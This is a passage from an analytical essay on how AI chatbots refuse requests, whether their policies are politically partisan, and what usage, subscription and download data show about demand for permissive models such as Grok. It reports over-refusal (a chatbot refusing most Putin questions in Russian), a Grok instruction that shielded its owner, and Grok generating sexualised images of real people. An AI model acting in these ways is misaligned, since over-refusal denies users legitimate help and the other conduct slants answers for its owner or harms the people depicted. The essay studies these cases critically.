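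Refusals also burden some users more than others. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English, though Russian speakers have at least as much reason to ask. A cautious company may consider refusal safe because it is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, so it can easily underestimate this harm.

It also matters who decides how a model behaves. Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse the basic rules behind it. AI companies are not governments, but OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million monthly users, and nobody outside them approved the guidelines their raters use. Timoneda observes that whoever controls a system's political behaviour can change it without notice, and that no outside body checks its political content.

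That is a serious reason to distrust a small group of firms, including xAI. A company whose model refuses less can still shape the answers it gives. If the worry is concentration, the natural remedy is many models with different leanings, which Fisher and colleagues call neutrality through diversity. This would work only if users knew which way each model leaned, so Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" listing a model's biases and where they came from. They admit that a market with many models could also spread unsafe systems and false information.

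### A value stance need not be partisan

Iwasa thinks that even the minimal state libertarians recommend doesn't escape the problem, because it favours libertarian ideology over the others. In the same way, minimal refusal favours people who rank liberty above protection. Rawls faced a related complaint, that his liberalism was "arbitrarily biased in favor of individualism". In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988), he set out to correct this and other misunderstandings.

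A developer that chooses to refuse as little as possible takes a position on a contested value, liberty, without necessarily favouring a political party. A charity worker who wants frank advice on drug doses and a hobbyist who wants to load his own ammunition may vote for opposite parties and both want a model that answers, while a conservative Christian parent and a feminist campaigner may both want it to refuse to make sexual images.

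A developer's caution is also a value stance. In Timoneda's experiment, Google's Gemma 4 never took a position on abortion, no matter who asked. That stance favours restraint and, as far as the experiment could show, was not partisan. An assistant is partisan when its treatment of a request depends on which side benefits, and this can happen however often it refuses. For example, an assistant that refuses almost nothing is still partisan if it argues well for one party and badly for the other.

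Minimal refusal can help one party more without making the developer partisan, which depends on whether it would drop the rule if the benefits went the other way. Critics sometimes reply that this distinction is too sharp, since one party's supporters may want more of what cautious models refuse and so would benefit more from minimal refusal. But by that standard, any rule that one side happened to like better would be partisan.

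### Four requests under three policies

Three hypothetical developers take different approaches, though no real company fits any of them exactly. The first is cautious, so its model declines requests likely to degrade or injure people and takes no side on contested questions. The second developer's model refuses as little as possible, and only what the law forbids. The third is partisan, and its model helps the developer's political allies, however it is advertised.

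| Request | Cautious | Minimal refusal | Partisan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crude joke about a politician | Declines or offers something milder, for any party | Writes it, for any party | Writes it about opponents and softens it for allies |
| A case for closed borders, or for open ones | Sets out both cases | Writes whichever case the user wants | Writes one well and hedges the other |
| A sexualised image of a real person | Declines | Declines only where the law forbids it | Its politics give no answer, unless the person is an ally |
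| Criticism of the company's owner | Gives criticism that has evidence behind it, without insults | Writes it, insults included | Plays it down or leaves out the evidence |

A cautious developer has its model refuse the crude joke about a politician, and a developer that refuses as little as possible has its model write it, but both developers treat the parties alike. They disagree about whether crudeness does enough harm to be worth preventing, and a person could take either side without knowing which politician the joke was about.

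The borders request tests usefulness more than harm. An even-handed summary is of little use to a student who has to argue for open borders in a debate. It is more useful to a reader who wants to understand the issue, although Fisher and colleagues warn that presenting every view can overwhelm people and make weak claims look as credible as strong ones. A model that refuses little will write the student's argument. But a policy of refusing little doesn't settle what the model should say when someone asks for its own opinion, as people do in nearly all of Musk's screenshots of Grok. A company can therefore refuse little, as promised, and still slant the answers however it likes.

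The benefits and harms of the image fall on two people, the one who asks for it and the one whose face is in it, and their politics are irrelevant. Refusing just what the law prohibits gives a clear result only where the law is clear. Elsewhere, a developer committed to few refusals still has to decide what to do, and it can't settle the question by appealing to the user's freedom alone, because the freedom of the person in the picture is also at stake.

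Cautious and minimal developers come closest to agreeing about criticism of the person who runs the company. Both would let a user read well-founded criticism of Elon Musk on Grok or of Sam Altman on ChatGPT, though they would differ over insults. Only the partisan developer has a reason to hide the evidence, so asking for such criticism is a useful first test of a model.

### Does the seller keep the rule when it hurts?

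A general rule about refusals applies to kinds of request, regardless of which political side they serve. "Write crude jokes about public figures" is such a rule. If a company follows it, swapping one politician for another in a request should not change whether the model writes the joke.

Many tests that swap the target of a request reveal little about the seller's motives. When Grok mocks a Democrat, xAI could be following a rule about free expression, or its staff could simply enjoy the joke. These explanations predict different responses to a request for a joke about Musk. A test of a seller's sincerity should therefore use requests where following the rule goes against the seller's interests, and check whether the model complies as readily as it does elsewhere.

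Testing a model for political bias in its refusals takes many attempts, because models answer partly by chance. Suppose someone asks model A for 100 crude jokes about the seller's opponents and 100 about its allies, and it writes 95 of the first set and 60 of the second. Model B, given the same requests, writes 60 of each. Model A has refused 22.5% of the requests and model B 40%. A is therefore freer by the measure sellers like to advertise, but it is also partisan, because it refuses jokes about the seller's allies far more often than jokes about its opponents.

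Grok's record on this test is mixed. The February 2025 instruction that shielded Musk and Trump was a clear failure, although xAI removed it quickly. The later instruction not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs counts in the company's favour. But xAI changed Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilisation after Musk complained about it. Having promised to pursue truth "whether politically correct or not", xAI should have kept the answer, or at least had a better reason for changing it.

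Gab is a more unusual case because Torba openly markets Arya as right-wing. He never claimed it was even-handed, so a right-wing slant in its answers wouldn't contradict his marketing. He also claims that the Gab platform allows various views. That claim can be tested, and the Far-Left Helen character is some evidence for it.

Perplexity's version of R1 passed the company's test on subjects that the Chinese government censors. That test was easier than it may seem, because an American firm risks very little by being frank about those subjects and may even win customers. A harder test would use subjects on which American users, investors or officials would rather not hear a frank answer, or questions about Perplexity's own conduct.

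Cautious developers should be checked the same way. OpenAI's published rules for its models include the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". Someone could check whether ChatGPT is as forthcoming about lawsuits against OpenAI as about lawsuits against xAI.

The prompts in each pair have to match, which is difficult. If one executive has done more wrong than another, an honest answer will be more critical of him, and a tester who demanded equal severity would be demanding a dishonest one. Fisher and colleagues similarly note that the quality of available information may differ between political viewpoints. It is safer to compare whether the model answers, how thoroughly, and by what standard of evidence.

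Passing would not make a developer neutral. A company would pass if, for friends and enemies alike, it put liberty ahead of protection. That would show that the ranking was a principle, but the company would still be putting liberty first.

With images, the relevant harm is being shown in a way one did not choose. Musk posted a picture of himself while Grok's users were undressing other people in images. Because he chose to post it, it is weak evidence of whether the company would have left up one that he hated.

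## What do users, payments and downloads show about demand?

In its share filing, SpaceX called Grok a "truth-seeking" model and reported that more than 100 million accounts use its AI features each month. People may use those features for reasons other than Grok's loose limits or Musk's opinions, so the count doesn't show demand for either.

The clearest test of demand for a safety posture would be to let people choose between two assistants that differ only in what they refuse, with the same price, quality and ease of access. If 700 out of 1,000 people picked the one that refuses less, its posture would probably be the reason. If that assistant were also free, or built into an app those people already used every day, they might be choosing it for price or convenience. Measuring demand for a political slant would need a separate experiment, with two assistants that refuse equally often but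 lean in different political directions.

No company sells two models that differ only in how often they refuse. Grok differs from ChatGPT in quality, price, fame, ownership and location as well as in refusals, so figures on use, payment and downloads don't isolate demand for fewer refusals.

### How many people use Grok

SpaceX counted about 550 million monthly users across X and Grok in March 2026. About 117 million of them used Grok's AI features, up from 89 million in December 2025. SpaceX counts accounts rather than people and warns that its totals may include bots.

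Most of those users already had easy access to Grok through X, a social network that people visit for other reasons. Someone who tags Grok once under a friend's post presumably counts for the month just as a daily user does. Social Media Today drew the opposite lesson from the same filing, that "only around 21%" of X's users touch Grok at all. Both readings are fair, because X gives Grok a large audience, but roughly four in five X accounts don't use it even though doing so takes almost no effort.

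For comparison, ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users in June 2026, according to Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026). Its market share depends heavily on what one counts. Hale puts it below 50%, while EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate of more than 81% of visits to six chatbots that September. Both figures can be right if ChatGPT's users come back more often than other chatbots' users.

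Grok looks strongest in the data on phone apps. Kantrowitz (2026), in *New Data*, published the research firm Apptopia's estimates of daily chatbot app users in the United States. Grok's share rose from 1.6% in January 2025, when its separate app was new, to 15.2% a year later, while ChatGPT's fell from 69.1% to 45.3%. These people had opened an AI app, so the estimate depends less on X than the 117 million figure does, and it is the best evidence that many Americans chose Grok on purpose.

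That growth did not last. Barchart reported that the research firm Sensor Tower found Grok's monthly users fell 5% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, based on data for April and May, and that downloads were 22% lower than a year earlier. In November, EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) still gave the March count.

### Who pays, and for what

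Paying is a stronger sign of demand than trying something free. SpaceX had about 1.9 million subscribers to the three SuperGrok plans, or 1.6% of the people who used Grok's features. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Top analyst*, compared this share with roughly 5% for ChatGPT in 2025.

Bundling makes that comparison less certain. Another 4.4 million people paid for X Premium or Premium+, subscriptions to the social network that include access to Grok. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, note that when demand is high, Grok's public replies now go only to Premium subscribers. If all 4.4 million had paid because of Grok, the paying share would be 6.3 million out of 117 million, or 5.4%, slightly above ChatGPT's. If none had, it would be 1.6%. The true share is somewhere between, probably nearer 1.6%, since X Premium has other attractions.

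The 117 million is also an awkward base for calculating the share of users who subscribe, because many of them were reading X, whereas most of ChatGPT's users chose to go to ChatGPT. If only 40 million people had sought out Grok's own app or website, the 1.9 million subscribers would be nearly 5% of that group. Nobody outside SpaceX can check how many people did so.

A survey of the general population avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on how a company defines a user. Recon Analytics surveyed 260,000 Americans and found that 0.174% paid for Grok in the second quarter of 2026, against more than 6% for ChatGPT, according to Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead*. Only about 450 respondents paid for Grok, but sampling error could not explain a gap of more than thirty to one. Some people who pay for X Premium and use Grok every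 day may not have said that they pay for Grok.

| Measure | Grok | ChatGPT or OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, 2026 | 117 million (March) | More than 1 billion (June) |
| Share of daily US chatbot-app users, January 2026 | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| Share of users who pay | 1.6%, or up to 5.4% with X Premium | Roughly 5% (2025) |
| Share of Americans who pay, second quarter of 2026 | 0.174% | More than 6% |
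| Business adoption, as tracked by the firm Ramp, June 2026 | 3% | 40% |

Grok does best where people can easily try it for free, and worst where someone has to pay. That would make sense if much of its use came from curiosity, or if it were a weaker product. Keith Snyder, an equities analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, thinks the 1.6% partly reflects the model's quality, since "other people can do everything better right now". Evan Bailyn, whose company tracks how many prospects become customers, called Grok a "nice to have" addition to X. Vineet Kumar, who researches free products with paid upgrades, said that, in general, a generous free version gives people less reason to upgrade.

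These explanations are opinions rather than measurements, and none involves refusals or politics. If any of them is right, the low figure is weak evidence of whether people like Grok's stance. It still puts a rough limit on how strongly they like it, because if millions of people badly wanted an assistant that refuses little, some would pay for one even if it wrote slightly worse code.

SpaceX describes the paid plans as offering "expanded access" and "higher usage limits", and does not promise subscribers more candid answers. Paying did give users a more permissive product for one period, after xAI restricted image generation to subscribers in January 2026, so people who signed up that month may have done so for the images.

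Business figures are poor evidence of what individuals want. Ramp's figure is 3% for xAI and 40% each for Anthropic and OpenAI. Another research firm, Enterprise Technology Research, found that 7% of companies were actively using Grok, according to Republic World, which adds that most companies want help with coding or writing emails. An accounts department gains nothing from an assistant that answers "spicy questions" and may worry about what it will write to a customer. The figures do count against the idea that caution drives buyers away, because Anthropic was level with OpenAI even though its model, Claude, mostly declined to take a position on abortion in Timoneda's experiment.

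### Why SpaceX's AI revenue is the wrong number

SpaceX's AI revenue grew much faster than Grok's audience. The division that contains Grok, X and the company's data centres took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the division's revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third.

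Most of this money came from renting out computers, so it doesn't show a boom in demand for the "only non-woke AI". *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026) names Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI as the tenants and describes Grok as overshadowed by its rivals. Social Media Today, citing the filing, put Anthropic's rent at $15 billion a year. Musk had called Anthropic "evil", according to Republic World, but the rent from Anthropic and another "woke" competitor in his screenshots now helps pay for the machines that train Grok.

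The revenue figure that bears on demand is smaller and older. Income from X and Grok subscriptions together rose by $365 million in 2025. Like the subscriber count, that figure combines the two products, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from Grok.

### The surge of January 2026

Over the turn of the year, Grok's image tools let almost anyone make sexualised pictures of real people, and then xAI began to restrict the tools. This unplanned change was the nearest thing to an experiment on permissiveness. If people had come to Grok for what it allowed, some should have left after the restrictions began.

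Downloads of the app peaked at over 20 million in January and had fallen to 8.3 million by April, Republic World reported, citing the firm AppMagic. The outlet attributes much of the January growth to the image feature. The timing fits, since Grok's account was flooding X with such images around the new year.

Grok, however, was already gaining visitors before the pictures became notorious. Similarweb estimates that its site had 271 million visits in December and 314 million in January, the fourth straight month of growth. Of January's unique visitors, 53.8% were new, the highest share for any major chatbot. They may have come for the images, because of the news coverage, or because a friend recommended the app. SpaceX's own count of Grok users was higher in March than in December despite the new limits, though it includes people who only used Grok on X. Downloads also track new users, so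 they can fall sharply while existing users stay.

I would be inclined to read the surge as real demand for permissiveness, of a narrow kind. 

January's downloads reflected demand for altering other people's photographs, which is very different from wanting frank political answers or a darker crime novel. A company would be wrong to treat them as evidence of demand for free expression.

### What people ask Grok on X

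People's requests to Grok are also evidence of what they value in it. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) collected 169,137 exchanges in which someone tagged Grok on X between 7 March and 28 May 2025. Google's Gemma 3 model sorted each request into one of nine categories.

| What the user wanted | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Information, such as who is in a picture | 36.6% |
| A check on whether something is true | 17.8% |
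| A debate, such as who is right in an argument | 12.5% |
| Humour | 9.9% |
| An explanation, summary or translation of a post | 4.4% |
| Harassment | 0.4% |
| Casual chat, images and everything else | 18.4% |

The first two rows make up 54.4% of the requests, and nearly four in five requests were replies to something already on X. People mostly used Grok to look things up. ChatGPT could also identify the film a clip comes from, so Grok's advantage for these requests is that users can ask without leaving the conversation.

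Politics was the most common topic, at 38% of exchanges, narrowly ahead of entertainment. This is compatible with Musk's theory, because someone who distrusts other assistants might bring a political claim to Grok for that reason. But a person who asks "Is this true?" may have chosen Grok for its candour or because it was already there, and the categories don't distinguish between the two.

The small share of harassment is reassuring, but the evidence for it is limited. Two research assistants checked 500 of the model's labels, and its average accuracy on intent was about 77%, giving equal weight to requests that did and didn't belong to each category. Because harassment made up only 0.4%, a modest number of labelling mistakes could change its share a good deal. Bobek and colleagues also collected their data more than six months before the flood of sexualised images, so their figures describe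 an earlier Grok with different tools.

One study of a random sample of Grok's replies found that 76.8% of users asked Grok only once and fewer than 1.5% asked five times or more. It calls the adoption widespread but shallow. Sampling may explain part of the shallowness, because a person's other requests may have fallen outside the sample. If a sample caught one exchange in ten, someone who had tagged Grok ten times and appeared in the data at all would have about a 59% chance of appearing exactly once. The published figures don't show how many of the one-time users were regulars.

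The period was also the first three months after Grok began answering on X, when many people were just trying it out. Later data show that people at least kept asking it whether posts were true. In a 10% sample of replies on X from January and February 2026, Wack and Warren found 47,899 that tagged Grok and used one of four phrases, such as "is this true", which implies about 480,000 in two months. The model they used to sort these requests classified 24.4% as rhetorical or containing no question, as when a user tags Grok to mock whoever wrote the post.

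Grok declined to judge only 2.1% of the 24,439 posts for which Wack and Warren recovered an answer. It rated 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed. Users who want a straight verdict therefore usually get one, which may be part of the appeal. But Grok isn't the only model that gives such verdicts. Wack and Warren gave a sample of the same posts to a model from Perplexity, and among the posts it could settle, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones.

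### Do Republicans choose Grok?

Users on X can tag either Grok or Perplexity's bot in the same thread. The two are about equally easy to reach, so comparing them is fairer than most comparisons. Wack and Warren describe a study by Renault, Mosleh and Rand that drew on about 1.56 million English-language fact-checking requests to the two bots between February and September 2025. The people who asked Grok skewed Republican, and those who asked Perplexity skewed Democratic.

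Users of both bots were on X, so the platform's own political mix can't explain the difference between them. How often the bots refuse probably doesn't explain it either, because Perplexity has also advertised its openness, with its uncensored version of DeepSeek's R1. Loyalty to Musk or dislike of him is a likelier reason. Republicans may also have expected Grok to agree with them, in which case the finding would be evidence of demand for a political slant.

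Grok's accuracy gives users little reason to prefer or avoid it. On 188 posts, Grok's verdicts matched a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. A partisan user could use these numbers to justify trusting whichever bot they already liked.

To separate people's views of a model from their views of its owner, an experimenter would have to hide the names. Participants could read two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for one. A refusal would usually lose because the voter didn't get what they asked for. These votes would be useful evidence about wrongful refusals, since someone who asked how to kill a frozen program has good reason to prefer the answer.

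User votes would be weaker evidence about a model's overall approach to refusals. A woman may vote for the model that helps with her own violent short story and still want it to refuse a stranger who uploads her holiday photograph. Her votes on her own requests record what she wants as a user, but not what she wants as a possible target. Sellers of unfiltered models likewise hear from the people making requests, not from the people those requests might target.

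Refusals may also be too rare to decide which assistant most people use. Someone who sends five ordinary requests a day, and is refused once in every hundred, will see a refusal about every three weeks. Most people would put up with that for better answers on the other days.

People who mind refusals can keep a second assistant for when the first one declines. Kantrowitz reports that 20% of chatbot users had at least two apps by the end of 2025, up from 5% two years earlier. Someone who works in ChatGPT and uses Grok only when ChatGPT refuses would add almost nothing to Grok's share of sessions and would probably never subscribe, even though "unfiltered" models are marketed to such users. Low use and few subscriptions are therefore compatible with a real but occasional wish for fewer refusals.

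### What a download counts

Comparing an open-weight model with its uncensored copy is close to an ideal test of demand, because both are free, nearly equal in ability, and available from the same website. If many people chose the copy, it would be hard to attribute that to price or a famous owner.

Download counts don't show why people download a model. A novelist, a fraudster, a security tester, someone who wants sexual role-play and a curious student each add one to the total. So does someone who wants privacy and picks the uncensored copy because it came first in a search, although the original would have been just as private. The total also includes people who object to progressive answers, and they may be disappointed, since much of Qwen's slant survived the editing in Ko's test.

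The download count can also overstate or understate the number of users. A programmer who sets up the same model on five machines may download it five times. One copy can also serve a website with thousands of visitors, or be passed between friends on a memory stick, without raising the count.

The growing number of uncensored models is no better a measure of demand, because a hobbyist can post a model that nobody runs.

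The applications people build are better evidence of demand than the models they download, because building takes more effort. Among the applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub, general chatbots were the largest group, and sexual role-play and storytelling were a small one. None of the main functions was political. This is more consistent with demand for tools that follow instructions than with demand for anti-woke ones, though some of the general chatbots could be political assistants.

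### What the sellers and their rivals do

Companies see figures that outsiders don't, so their decisions are indirect evidence of what they think customers want. Venice and Gab both sell unfiltered models but also offer more cautious mainstream ones, which they wouldn't need if uncensored answers were enough to keep customers. SpaceX, too, now advertises Grok to businesses on speed and price.

Cautious companies have loosened their restrictions. In February 2025 OpenAI revised the rules for its models to promote what it called intellectual freedom, and the "No topic is off limits" heading dates from that time. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for age-verified adults, on the principle of treating "adult users like adults". OpenAI later paused the plan.

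The rule suggests that OpenAI saw a disadvantage in refusing to discuss things, but it doesn't show what the disadvantage was. OpenAI may have been responding to user complaints, competition from Grok, or political critics. The rule also falls far short of minimal refusal, since a model can discuss any topic and still decline to write a working recipe for a poison. The pause is equally ambiguous as evidence of demand, because unreliable age checks or the prospect of bad publicity can lead a company to shelve a feature that many people want. OpenAI had announced the feature, so it presumably expected customers for it.

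The US government is a separate source of demand, because in July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality".

Each time OpenAI or Google removes a refusal, Grok and Dolphin also become a little less distinctive. Someone who left ChatGPT in 2023 because it wouldn't discuss a touchy subject may find in 2026 that it will, and cancel SuperGrok. SpaceX would then lose a subscriber who still wants fewer refusals.
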